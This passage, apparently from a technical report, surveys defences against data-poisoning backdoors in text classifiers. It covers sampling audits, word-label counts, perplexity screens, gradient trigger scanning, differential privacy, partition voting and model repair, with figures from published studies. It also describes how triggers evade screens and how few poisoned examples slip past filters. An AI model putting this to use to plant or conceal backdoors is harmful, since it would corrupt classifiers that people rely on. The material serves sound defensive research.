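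A tester can do better by choosing the phrases. A company worried about its own or its competitors' products can put each name into 100 plainly negative sentences and count how many the model classifies as positive. A thousand names make 100,000 test texts, which a small fine-tuned classifier can process for less than a dollar at the prices Valdes Gonzalez reports. Even the weaker attack on the film title, which caused 49% of negative sentences to be classified as positive, would be obvious in such a test. But the test covers only the phrases the tester thought to try.

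### Reading the training data

If 50 of about 67,500 training examples are poisoned, a person who reads 1,000 at random has a 53% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 3,900.

A person can read a poisoned example without recognising it, because a negative review labelled "positive" looks like an ordinary mistake. At the error rates that Northcutt and colleagues found in IMDB, a sample of 1,000 reviews would include about 7 plainly wrong labels and another 22 debatable ones. Two wrong labels on reviews with the same odd phrase would be more suspicious, but the chance of drawing two or more of the 50 poisoned examples in a sample that size is only 17%.

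An automatic audit like the one by Northcutt and colleagues can cover every example, but the model it uses may have learned the same backdoor. Auditors usually divide the data into parts and judge each part with a model trained on the others. With ten parts, each model still trains on about 45 of the 50 poisoned examples. If it learns the trigger, its predictions match the planted labels and the audit flags none of them. A model trained only on trusted data would avoid this problem. Checking each supplier's batch separately can also miss a backdoor, because examples that are harmless alone can plant one as part of a mixture.

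### Counting words and labels

A program can also count how often each word occurs with each label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a test of this kind for artefacts. They assume that in a task that calls for understanding language, no single word should reveal the label. With two equally common labels, each word should then occur with each label about half the time. If a word occurs n times, and a share p̂ of those occurrences have a certain label, the test computes

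z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Here p₀ is the share expected if the word and the label were independent. It is 1/2 for two balanced labels and 1/3 for the three labels of SNLI. The result, z, is how many standard deviations the observed share is from p₀.

If a word occurs k times, always with the same one of two balanced labels, p̂ is 1 and z is the square root of k. A z of 2 would be mildly surprising for one word, but a vocabulary of 20,000 words can produce hundreds of such scores by chance. Keeping the probability of any false alarm at 5% requires a threshold of about 4.7. A word that always has the same label reaches that threshold after 23 occurrences by this formula, which is an approximation, or 20 by an exact calculation. Gardner and colleagues used a stricter level of 1% for the 28,000 words in SNLI, which puts the threshold near 5.

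An invented word that occurs in 50 poisoned reviews and nowhere else has a z of 7.1, well above the threshold. Twenty label-flipped examples, which were enough for Raghuram and colleagues' attack, would be borderline. The count does not depend on whether the labels are right, so it also works on clean-label poison. It should work better there, because clean-label attacks usually need more examples. The 3,000 that Gupta and Krishna needed on SST-2 would give a rare trigger word a z of about 55.

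The test can raise false alarms. A word of praise that occurs 500 times, 90% of them in positive reviews, has a z of 18, far more than the invented word. Gardner and colleagues would call this an artefact too, because a competent reader doesn't judge a review by whether it contains "amazing", but they accept that the word is useful to someone who only wants an accurate classifier. A high z is also strong evidence of a link between a word and a label, even when the link itself is weak. A word that occurs 14,000 times, 52% of them with one label, also reaches 4.7. In SNLI, the words with the highest scores for the neutral label are "for" and "to".

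Even these slight links affect trained models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as inputs to a model fine-tuned on SNLI, and compared the 50 highest-scoring words for each label with the 50 lowest. The average probability the model gave the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. On a much smaller inference dataset, with a different model, the difference was about 2 points. One-word inputs are unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues note, so a model may treat the words differently in full sentences.

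### The word count as a filter against poison

In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, Xuanli He, Qiongkai Xu and colleagues used the test to filter training data. Their program flags only words whose z lies about 18 standard deviations from the mean, then discards every training example where such a word occurs with the suspicious label. The researchers poisoned 20% of each training set with one of three triggers: several rare words, a fixed sentence, or a paraphrase that gave every poisoned text the same grammatical structure.

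They also tested three filters that use the internal vectors of a model trained on the poisoned data. PCA finds the direction in which the vectors vary most and removes the examples furthest along it. Clustering looks for a separate group of vectors among texts with the same label. DAN, from *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022), compares each text's vectors with those of texts known to be clean. Each cell in the table gives the share of poisoned SST-2 examples that the filter missed, then the share of clean ones it removed.

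| Filter | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Grammatical structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 66.2% / 33.4% | 64.8% / 35.1% | 59.7% / 39.7% |
| Clustering | 7.7% / 14.4% | 2.5% / 14.6% | 0.7% / 6.2% |
| DAN | 0.2% / 16.1% | 0.1% / 19.0% | 80.9% / 45.0% |
| Word count | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 24.6% | 1.2% / 26.5% |

The word count worked well against all three triggers, even the grammatical one, because the paraphrases happened to use certain words more often. But it sometimes also removed a quarter of the clean examples. This hardly lowered accuracy on SST-2, which has many examples to spare, but losing the same share would be too much for a project with 2,000 labels.

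A filter can catch nearly all the poison and still fail, because the attack depends on how many poisoned examples remain. On SST-2, clustering missed only 2.5% of the fixed-sentence poison, or about 340 examples, and the attack still succeeded every time. On AG News, a filter that combined words with grammatical features missed 7.2% of the grammatical poison, or about 1,550 examples, and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. On a dataset of questions paired with sentences, the combined filter left only about 100 poisoned examples. RoBERTa-base then gave the planted answer on 60% of the texts with the trigger. BERT-base did so on 19%, compared with 4% for an unpoisoned model.

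A poison rate of 20% also makes the problem unrealistically easy. Anyone who read ten random examples would see a poisoned one with a probability of 89%. Xuanli He and colleagues therefore repeated the grammatical attack at lower rates. These are the shares of poison that three filters missed on the question dataset, which has 100,000 training examples:

| Poison rate | Clustering | DAN | Word count |
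|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 24.7% | 40.2% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 100.0% | 74.8% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 99.3% | 71.8% | 0.4% |

When 1% of the training examples were poisoned, clustering and DAN barely helped, and the attack still succeeded about 85% of the time after either one. The word count reduced the success rate from 87% to 4%. On SST-2 at the same poisoning rate, however, the word count missed about 115 of the poisoned examples (17%), and the attack still succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 17% for an unpoisoned model.

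None of these tests went below 1%, and fifty examples in 67,000 are 0.07%. The cut-off of 18 standard deviations would probably miss them. If no word had any real link to a label, the words' z-scores would have a standard deviation of about 1, and a word that always occurs with the same label would need 324 occurrences to reach the cut-off. Real words spread the scores more widely, so the trigger would need even more occurrences. A lower cut-off would catch rarer triggers but also flag many words of ordinary praise and complaint. Somebody would have to check the flagged words, which is feasible for a few hundred. They would easily notice an invented word but might overlook an actor's name.

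The test can only find features that the program counts. A trigger phrase made of common words may leave each word's score almost unchanged, so the program has to count phrases as well. Testing a million phrases instead of 20,000 words raises the required number of occurrences only from 23 to 30, but it produces many more false alarms. Writing style is harder to count, and Xuanli He and colleagues did not test it as a trigger. Wallace and colleagues' concealed examples don't contain the trigger phrase, so counting that phrase would not reveal them.

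A trigger word that also occurs in ordinary text has a lower z-score. If the word appears in k poisoned examples and n ordinary ones, and the ordinary ones are split evenly between the two labels, z is k/√(n + k). Fifty poisoned reviews and 400 ordinary ones give a z of only 2.4. However, the ordinary reviews also weaken the backdoor. In the toy model from the previous section, the 200 negative ones would be more than enough to stop it. The word count has a firmer basis than most screens because both the test and the model respond to a surplus of one label over the other.

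### Looking for odd text

Many poisoned examples read strangely, and a language model can measure this as perplexity. Wallace and colleagues tested this approach on their concealed examples, which are rarely fluent English. They ranked 6,970 training texts by perplexity under GPT-2, leaving out the sentence fragments that make up most of SST-2. The 622 texts with the highest perplexity, 9% of the total, included 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. That is four times as many as a random sample of the same size would contain, but 97% of the texts an inspector would have to read were not poisoned, since ordinary film reviews also contain many odd sentences.

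Ranking the training texts by their internal vectors worked better. For each text, Wallace and colleagues measured the distance between its summary vector and that of the nearest misclassified test sentence containing the trigger. An inspector starting with the nearest texts would find 42 of the 50 poisoned examples after reading 1,555 texts. The method misses some because many poisoned examples were not close to the trigger sentences, and before poisoning many were even further away than ordinary reviews. It also requires knowing the trigger, so it is useful for cleaning up after somebody has noticed a fault.

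Some kinds of trigger lower a text's perplexity instead of raising it. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues measured how four kinds changed the perplexity of SST-2 test sentences. On average, rare words raised it by 413 and a change of writing style raised it by 228, while an added sentence lowered it by 142 and a fixed grammatical structure lowered it by 167. A screen based on perplexity would therefore rate sentences with either of the last two triggers as less suspicious than the originals.

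*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to single words. It measures a text's perplexity p₀, removes word i and measures the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The difference p₀ − pᵢ is the word's suspicion score. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest of the text to the classifier. It was designed to clean texts when the model is in use, so it can protect a model that already has a backdoor.

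On SST-2 with a rare word as the trigger, ONION found 76% of the trigger words, and 56% of the words it deleted from the poisoned texts were triggers. The attack success rate on BERT fell from 100% to 38%, and clean accuracy fell by about one point. When the trigger stayed in the text, the attack always worked. When the trigger was a whole inserted sentence, ONION reduced the success rate only from 100% to 76%, because removing one word from a fluent sentence doesn't make the text much easier to predict.

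Other researchers have had worse results. Gupta and Krishna used the official ONION program and reduced the success rate of a label-flipped attack on SST-2 to 28%, but accuracy on clean sentences fell from 95.3% to 59.5%. On the Enron emails it fell from 99.4% to 65.8%. The choice of threshold may not explain the loss on SST-2, since Qi and colleagues report that changing it hardly affected accuracy there. When Xuanli He and colleagues used ONION to screen training data, it made almost no difference to any of the attacks. ONION is also slow, because it computes a new perplexity for every word. In another group's tests it processed one IMDB review every 20 seconds, so the 25,000 training reviews would take nearly six days.

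BFClass combines odd words with label counts. Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, started from ELECTRA, a pretrained transformer that predicts which tokens in a text are replacements for the original ones. Their method has three steps:

1. ELECTRA picks the most suspicious word in each training example.
2. For each word picked, the program counts how often this happened with each label. It keeps the word if the highest count is large enough for a working backdoor.
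3. The program removes the examples in which ELECTRA picked one of these words. It also takes the word out of any other example that contains it, and discards the example if the poisoned model's answer changes.

The researchers tested BFClass on three datasets. In each test, they used five fairly common words as triggers and poisoned 1% of the examples for each word. BFClass found every trigger and flagged no other word. It removed 95% to 97% of the poisoned examples, and 95% to 98% of the examples it removed were poisoned. The attack success rate fell from 91–95% to 11–16%, about the same as for a model trained on the clean examples alone.

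These are the best figures for any screen discussed here, but they depend on the threshold in the second step, which Li and colleagues derived from attacks on IMDB that succeeded more than 90% of the time. For a very rare word, the threshold is 0.15% of the training set, or 64 examples out of 42,500, so 50 poisoned examples would fall below it. It is higher for common words. Because the threshold is a share of the data, it would rise to 1,500 examples in a training set of a million, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number an attacker needs would hardly rise. BFClass also handles only single words.

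### Internal vectors and influence

Filters that use internal vectors can be built without knowing what kind of feature the trigger is. Fine-tuning has to move poisoned texts to the planted label's side of the decision boundary, and it may move them along a different path from ordinary texts with that label, so they can form a separate cluster. Cui and colleagues based a simple clustering method called CUBE on this idea, and report that it effectively removes poisoned examples. The poison rates in their attack experiments ranged from 1% to 20%. In Xuanli He and colleagues' tests, an older clustering method failed at poison rates of 5% and below. A group of 50 poisoned texts among 30,000 with the same label is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

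Another approach is to estimate the influence of each training example, which is the change in a prediction that would result from training without it. Once somebody has noticed a wrong answer, they can rank the training examples by their influence on it and read those at the top. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so researchers approximate the influence.

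A poisoned example's influence can be hard to detect when the training data contains others like it. In the toy model, removing the only poisoned review lowers the trigger's weight by 0.95. Removing one of fifty lowers it by 0.02, because the other 49 have the same effect. A change that small is probably less than the difference between two training runs. Khaddaj and colleagues' detector for images therefore looks for a group of examples that strongly support one another's labels. It estimates this support from many models trained on random subsets of the data, which takes a lot of computation.

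### Scanning the trained model

A buyer who receives only the finished model has to search for the trigger by trying inputs or examining the weights. The simplest scan inserts every word in the vocabulary into, say, 100 ordinary texts and counts how often the answer changes to a given label. Li and colleagues compared this scan with BFClass. The scan found all the single-word triggers but also flagged many other words. Triggers made up only about 6% of the flagged words on IMDB, 43% on SST-2 and 32% on a set of Yelp reviews. Each dataset had five triggers, so the scan flagged roughly 90 words on IMDB. Li and colleagues suspect that many of the falsely flagged words share word pieces with a trigger. The scan and the clean-up that followed took 220 minutes on IMDB, compared with 26 for BFClass.

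Testing every possible phrase is infeasible. BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token sequences. Testing each in 100 texts, at 10,000 texts per second, would take more than 8,000 years.

Trigger reconstruction uses gradients instead of this search. The scanner keeps the model's weights fixed and inserts a few adjustable vectors into ordinary texts. It changes these vectors step by step to lower the loss for a chosen label, just as training changes weights, and then looks for real tokens with similar vectors. If a very small insertion makes the model label nearly every text "positive", the scanner reports a possible backdoor. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) lists the size of the change needed, training losses and the activity of individual neurons among the distinctive patterns that many detectors rely on.

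This works best when a backdoored label stands out from many others, but a sentiment classifier has only two. Clean models also respond to certain phrases. In earlier work, Wallace and different colleagues found that adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to negative reviews made an unpoisoned sentiment model classify them as positive. Finding a phrase that controls the answer therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted it. The buyer may still want to reject the model, because the phrase works whatever its origin.

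Two recent studies of text generators suggest further difficulties, though these may not apply to classifiers. Gradient search depends on partly correct triggers having a partial effect. Phrases similar to the trigger mostly did not activate the Llama backdoor studied by Souly and colleagues (2025), which may give the search little signal. Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that a language-switching trigger used some of the same attention heads as the model's normal language processing, so a scanner that looks for a separate backdoor component might find nothing unusual.

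Scanning is more promising for artefacts. Ravuru and Srivastava found the ten patterns behind their toxicity classifiers' answers without knowing in advance what to look for. Their method needs patterns common enough to show up in the data, so it would probably miss a phrase that occurs only 50 times.

### What theory rules out

A planted pattern and a natural one can produce identical training data, so a program given only that data cannot tell which it is. Additional information can settle the question, such as a trusted sample of reviews, the knowledge that one account submitted every review with the suspicious phrase, or what critics wrote elsewhere. Khaddaj and colleagues replace such information with the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more example of it changes the model's answers on other texts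 that contain it. Under this assumption, they can prove that their detector works. The assumption fails when a planted trigger is weaker than some natural feature, and sentiment datasets have strong natural features, such as a written score of "8/10".

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to show a different kind of limit on detection. In its scenario, a dishonest company trains a classifier for a customer and adds a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. If one part of the input contains a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the planted answer. Otherwise it answers exactly as the original classifier would. A customer who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find a single text on which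 the two models differ, and no feasible amount of testing will do that if the signature scheme is secure.

A customer who could inspect the network might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another construction that stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers and in which training changes only the last layer. The company draws the random numbers from a slightly altered distribution and then trains honestly. To tell the altered numbers from genuine ones, the customer would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

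Neither construction shows that poisoned data can produce an undetectable backdoor in a transformer. Both require control of the training program or the network's design, which someone who only contributes film reviews doesn't have. The proof that a backdoor can stay hidden even when the weights are inspected doesn't cover BERT, because all of BERT's layers change during fine-tuning. The results still rule out a general-purpose scanner that could certify any model from any supplier as free of backdoors. They leave open whether a buyer could remove a backdoor without detecting it, which is a question about training methods.

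### When the attacker knows the screen

Most detection rates were measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade the screen being tested. Against an attacker who knows about the screen, its reliability depends on how closely the property it measures is tied to what makes the backdoor work.

Screens for odd text are the easiest to evade, because a backdoor's trigger can be ordinary text. Film titles and actors' names are natural triggers, and two of the four kinds of trigger that Cui and colleagues measured made sentences more predictable. These screens are still worth running because they are simple and stop careless attacks.

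Screens based on internal vectors are harder to judge. The vectors depend on the model and on everyone else's examples, so someone who contributes only data can't set them directly. Chen and colleagues report that DAN withstands attackers who train a model to make its vectors for poisoned texts look normal. Their test covered one known countermeasure. It did not cover low poison rates, where DAN failed even though nobody was trying to evade it.

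The link between trigger and label is the hardest property to disguise, since it is what the model learns, but an attacker can still use a trigger based on a feature that the buyer doesn't count. Xuanli He and colleagues expect attackers to keep finding new triggers and defenders to keep adding features to detect them. They add that a feature needn't match the trigger exactly, since counting words caught most of the examples poisoned with a grammatical trigger.

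Reading a random sample of the training examples and testing on freshly collected data don't require guessing the trigger. Even an attacker who knows about the sampling can't know which examples a person will draw. But both checks can miss a fault that few examples show. If 50 of 67,500 training examples are poisoned, a buyer who reads 1,000 at random has about an even chance of seeing one.

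## Can training be made to resist or remove the fault?

A developer who cannot find 50 poisoned examples among 67,500 can still try to limit their effect during training. The developer can stop training before the model learns the trigger, limit how far any single example moves the weights, or train several models on different parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Voting offers provable protection, but for text the proof has so far covered only small numbers of poisoned examples or very short triggers. If a model already has the fault, its owner can try to repair it.

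### Stopping before the model learns the trigger

Wallace and colleagues tracked the success of their film-title attack during training. Accuracy on ordinary sentences rose quickly and then levelled off, while the attack success rate climbed more slowly. They trained the model until validation accuracy peaked, as developers usually do, and by then the backdoor worked. Stopping sooner gave a moderate defence but lowered accuracy somewhat.

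Early stopping relies on the model learning the task before the trigger, which is reasonable to expect when thousands of examples demonstrate the task and only a few dozen contain the trigger. It also worked against random label errors in IMDB. With a backdoor, though, the developer cannot tell when to stop, because validation accuracy hardly changes as the attack's success rate rises, and only someone who knows the trigger can measure that rate.

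*Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* tests fewer epochs, a lower learning rate and a restricted form of fine-tuning, all with RoBERTa-base. The restricted form freezes the pretrained network and adds small modules, such as low-rank adapters. A separate small network produces all the modules' weights from a short list of numbers, called the bottleneck. Cutting the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 lowered the success rate of a rare-word attack on SST-2 from 97% to 8%, while accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%.

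Triggers that change more of the text were harder to suppress. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success, on SST-2.

| Training | Added sentence | Writing style |
|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 94.9% / 99.9% | 94.2% / 86.2% |
| 2 epochs | 93.0% / 87.0% | 94.0% / 72.2% |
| 1 epoch | 90.8% / 35.2% | 93.8% / 61.8% |
| Bottleneck of 32 | 94.6% / 100% | 94.7% / 86.0% |
| Bottleneck of 1 | 92.8% / 42.2% | 91.4% / 60.9% |

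The attacks also succeeded more often when more of the training set was poisoned. With a bottleneck of 1, the rare-word attack succeeded 10% of the time when 2.5% of the training set was poisoned, and only 14% when 12.5% was. The success rate of an attack that gave every poisoned text the same grammatical structure rose from 42% at a poison rate of 10% to 66% at 20%. On AG News, training for fewer epochs or at a lower learning rate did little against this grammatical trigger, perhaps because the rewriting changed the texts so much that the model learned the trigger early.

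The bottleneck limits the modules less than its size suggests. Training also adjusts the layer that turns the bottleneck into weights, so even a single number can lead to any set of weights. A small bottleneck probably works mainly by making each training step change the weights less, as a lower learning rate does. This would fit the finding that ordinary LoRA gave little protection in the same experiments, and the backdoors that Clarke and colleagues taught a language model through rank-1 adapters.

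A model that ignores rare patterns also ignores genuine rare patterns. The same researchers mixed 6,920 film sentences with 464 news texts and trained one model to do both tasks. Shrinking the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 92.2% on the film sentences, but from 95.4% to 71.2% on the news texts. A moderation system trained this way could miss an uncommon form of abuse with little effect on its overall accuracy. Common annotation artefacts would remain, since a model learns frequent patterns early.

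The method in *Setting the Trap* relies on the opposite order. The researchers attach a small classifier, called a honeypot, to RoBERTa's lower layers, where it learns a rare-word trigger before it learns sentiment. They then train the main model with less weight on examples that the honeypot already classifies confidently. This might also reduce the weight of genuine reviews that contain an obvious word of praise.

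Freezing most of the network also has a drawback. If the pretrained model already contains a backdoor, updating only a few parameters can leave it in place (*Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, 2024).

### Limiting the influence of each example

Researchers developed differential privacy to keep a trained model from revealing whether a particular record was in its training data. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one example. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for any set S of possible trained models,

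Pr(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

When ε and δ are small, one example can hardly change which model comes out, whether the example is private or poisoned. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, applied the usual training procedure to poisoned text. Each step has three parts:

1. The program computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
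2. If a gradient is longer than a chosen limit c, the program scales it down to length c. This is called clipping.
3. The program adds up the gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σc to every entry, divides by the batch size and updates the weights.

Once a model has learned the task, mislabelled examples have far larger gradients than correctly labelled ones, so each has more influence on the model's updates. Clipping reduces this difference by capping the norm of each example's gradient at a threshold c. If c is small enough, both kinds of example have equal influence. Clipping then also shrinks every step, so it may work partly like a lower learning rate.

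The protection weakens as the number of poisoned examples grows. Suppose k poisoned examples all push the weights in the same direction, and training uses each one E times. Ignoring the learning rate and batch size, their total push is at most kEc. The noise from different steps partly cancels, so over T steps its typical size in that direction is σc√T, which does not depend on k. Eight epochs on IMDB in batches of 32 take about 6,300 steps, which gives noise of about 79c when σ is 1. A single poisoned example contributes at most 8c, much less than the noise, but a hundred can contribute up to 800c. The formal guarantee also weakens, because ε becomes kε for k examples. With ε = 0.1 and δ ignored, one example can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 1.1, while fifty can multiply it by up to 148.

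Xu and colleagues mostly used much less noise than this, because at σ = 1 BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell to 73%. At σ = 0.01, the noise in any one direction is smaller than the change a single example can cause, so the formal guarantee means little. The noise can still disrupt training because it affects all 110 million weights at once, but the case for the method rests on experiments.

In those experiments, the trigger was a two-word phrase at the start of the text, and the poisoned examples had flipped labels. The table gives BERT's accuracy, then its attack success minus the errors it makes on the same texts without the trigger. A slightly negative figure means BERT made slightly fewer errors with the trigger than without it.

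| Dataset (poisoned examples) | No defence | Clipping only | Noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (100) | 88.2% / 90.7% | 84.8% / −0.9% | 86.4% / 4.3% | 86.8% / 33.9% |
| DBPedia (500) | 95.6% / 75.1% | 99.2% / −0.2% | 99.1% / 0.0% | 99.2% / 44.5% |
| TREC (25) | 95.8% / 100% | 92.8% / 95.0% | 87.2% / 80.2% | 87.4% / 30.8% |

For IMDB and DBPedia, the last column uses both weaker clipping and weaker noise than the columns before it, so more of the attack remains. The undefended DBPedia model probably trained badly, since BERT reached 99% or more with clipping too loose to stop the attack. The defence did poorly on TREC, a set of questions averaging 11 words. Only settings that ruined accuracy brought attack success below 30%, perhaps because a two-word trigger makes up a large part of such a short text.

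Clipping can go abruptly from failing to working as the limit is lowered. On DBPedia, a limit of 0.0001 left attack success at 99.4%, and a limit of 0.00001 reduced it to about zero. Accuracy was 99.3% at the first limit and 99.2% at the second, so a developer who didn't know the trigger could not tell the two models apart by their accuracy.

A developer could plant a harmless trigger and tighten the limit until the trigger stopped working, but a setting that blocks one trigger may not block another. Xu and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, an older kind of text classifier, on DBPedia. At a limit of 0.000001, the plain phrase had almost no effect, but a trigger chosen using a trained model's gradients still succeeded 77% of the time.

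Training also takes longer. At that limit, BERT needed 8 epochs instead of 2 on IMDB, 12 instead of 2 on DBPedia and 32 instead of 3 on TREC. The experiments used only one number of poisoned examples per dataset, so they do not show how quickly the protection fails as an attacker adds more.

### Voting by models trained on separate examples

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes a defence with a certified guarantee, a proof that a prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training examples are corrupted. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of, say, 100 partitions based only on the example itself, so adding one example does not move the others. The developer trains a separate model on each partition and uses the label that the most models predict.

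An inserted example can affect only one partition, and so only one vote. Moving that vote from the leading label to the runner-up shrinks the gap between them by two. Inserting 29 examples can at worst turn an 80 to 20 vote into 51 to 49, which leaves the answer unchanged. Even a unanimous vote is safe against only 49 insertions, one fewer than the 50 that Wallace and colleagues used. Altering an existing example counts as deleting one and inserting another, which can affect two partitions, so the 80 to 20 vote is safe against only 14 alterations.

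The proof holds for any trigger and any wording of the poisoned examples, including examples that don't contain the trigger phrase. But each model learns from very little data. With 100 partitions, each model gets about 674 of SST-2's 67,439 examples. With 200, each would get about 337, and a vote of at least 151 to 49 would tolerate 50 insertions. Pecher and colleagues found that a small model needs about 350 labels on SST-2 to match a prompted language model, so models trained on 337 examples could plausibly cast useful votes.

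Extra clean data does little to protect a model trained in the ordinary way, but it strengthens partition voting. A million reviews divided into groups of 674 would train nearly 1,500 models, and up to about 740 insertions could not overturn a unanimous vote.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that no defence can do much better. It conjectures that if a task needs n clean examples for accurate predictions, a training set of size N can tolerate a number of poisoned examples proportional to N/n. The paper verifies this in several cases. With n = 350, N/n for SST-2 is about 190, although the conjecture does not fix the constant of proportionality. If the conjecture is right, tolerating more poison requires learning the task from fewer clean examples. *Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* describes a refinement in which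 the models' training sets overlap, so that each can be larger.

Guarantees for image classifiers vary widely with the task. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers on at least half of the test images against more than 500 images inserted into the training data, but for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they could do so against only nine.

Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *TextGuard*, tried partition voting on text, with much worse results. They split the 6,920-sentence version of SST-2 among 200 models, so each model had about 35 sentences. With 1% of the examples poisoned, or 69 sentences, they couldn't guarantee a correct answer for any test sentence. They could guarantee one for 12% of the test examples in HSOL, a dataset of offensive and harmless messages, and for none in AG News. The full SST-2 would give each model ten times as much data, so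 partition voting could do better against the same number of poisoned examples.

Voting also makes the classifier slower, because all 100 models must process every text. At the prices Valdes Gonzalez reports for SST-2, running 100 small encoders would cost $500 to $800 per million texts, at least as much as prompting a large language model.

### Dividing the words instead of the examples

Pei and colleagues' defence, TextGuard, divides each text into groups of words, using a fixed rule that always sends the same word to the same group. With three groups, "the ending is not bad" might become "bad the", "ending is" and "not", with the words in each group in a fixed order. The developer trains a separate model on each group's fragments, and each fragment keeps the label of the whole text. To classify a new text, the system divides it the same way and the models vote on its label.

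A one-word trigger can affect only one model, however many poisoned examples the training set contains. A trigger with several different words can affect at most one model per word. If the leading label is ahead by more votes than twice the number of trigger words, the trigger cannot change the answer. With seven groups, the proof therefore covers triggers of at most three different words, and it covers three only when all seven models agree. Sorting the words within each group extends the proof to triggers that rearrange a sentence.

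Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which the vote is right and provably stays right, whatever the trigger words are. Pei and colleagues measured it on texts whose correct label was not the planted one. With three groups and 1% of the training examples mislabelled, certified accuracy against a one-word trigger was 39% on SST-2, 62% on HSOL and 76% on AG News. These are the results on HSOL with seven groups:

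| Training labels | No trigger | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 82.9% | 64.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% |
| 10% flipped | 76.1% | 56.2% | 32.2% | 12.3% |
| 30% flipped | 39.0% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 3.5% |
| 10% flipped, ordinary training | 96.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last row gives measured accuracy under a particular attack, while the other rows give lower limits on accuracy for any trigger of the stated length. Accuracy falls a lot even without a trigger, because two or three words of a message give the model little information and may include "bad" but not the "not" before it.

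The proof has further limits. It compares the poisoned training set with one that has the same labels but no trigger words, so wrong labels can still do harm, as the fall from 82.9% to 39.0% shows. It offers little protection against poisoned examples that never contain the trigger phrase, like the concealed ones that Wallace and colleagues made. Long triggers are also a problem. "James Bond: No Time to Die" has six words, so a guarantee would need at least 13 groups, which would leave each model with one or two words of a typical SST-2 sentence.

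Pei and colleagues also built a practical version without the guarantee. Each model reads the whole test text in its original order, and during training only words that look like possible triggers are confined to one group. On HSOL, letting the models read the whole test text raised accuracy from 82% to 92% and cut the success rate of an added-sentence attack from 78% to 10%.

They compared this version with moderate fitting, using the bottleneck method, when 10% of the training examples carried the trigger and the planted label. Each cell again lists accuracy first, then attack success.

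| Dataset and trigger | Ordinary training | Moderate fitting | Practical TextGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare word | 91.2% / 100% | 87.5% / 16.0% | 89.5% / 15.7% |
| SST-2, added sentence | 91.2% / 100% | 87.1% / 91.7% | 89.2% / 19.1% |
| SST-2, grammar | 90.2% / 89.1% | 86.8% / 53.8% | 89.5% / 35.4% |
| AG News, rare word | 94.6% / 100% | 92.9% / 0.8% | 91.6% / 1.6% |
| AG News, added sentence | 94.5% / 100% | 92.5% / 99.8% | 91.7% / 1.3% |
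| AG News, grammar | 94.4% / 99.8% | 92.6% / 99.6% | 91.3% / 33.0% |

Moderate fitting again worked well against rare words. The attack's 16.0% success rate on SST-2 is close to the 12.5% of ordinary sentences that the same model gets wrong. But it worked poorly against added sentences, an attack that still succeeded 92% of the time on SST-2, compared with 42% in the original experiments. Pei and colleagues used BERT instead of RoBERTa, which may explain part of the difference.

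The reported figures are each method's best results after tuning. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack's success rate and tune to lower it, so results in practice may be worse for all the methods, including TextGuard. An attacker who knows how TextGuard divides words into groups can also spread the trigger over more of them. Doing this with a three-word trigger on HSOL raised the attack's success rate against practical TextGuard from 10% to 23%.

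### Repairing a finished model

The simplest repair is to continue fine-tuning on trusted examples. In the toy model from the section on decision boundaries, this does not change the trigger's weight unless some trusted reviews contain the phrase. In a real model, further training may weaken the backdoor but does not target it directly. An owner who knows the trigger can add correctly labelled counterexamples.

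Pruning removes parts of the network that stay inactive on trusted text, assuming that the backdoor uses capacity that ordinary text doesn't. Manoj and Blum's theory gives some reason to expect such spare capacity. But if a trigger shares attention heads with normal processing, as the one Lasnier and colleagues studied does, removing those heads would also damage the model's performance on ordinary text.

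*Fine-mixing* (2022) describes a repair that mixes the suspect model's weights with the original pretrained weights, which are often publicly available, and then fine-tunes the mixture on a small set of clean examples. The toy model suggests why this could do more than fine-tuning alone. With 50 poisoned reviews, the trigger's weight is 5.99, and a negative review with the phrase has an 88% probability of being classified as positive. If mixing keeps half of the change made by the original fine-tuning, and training on trusted reviews then restores the response to ordinary words, the trigger's weight stays at about 3 and the probability falls to 27%. Keeping 30% of the change would reduce it to 10%.

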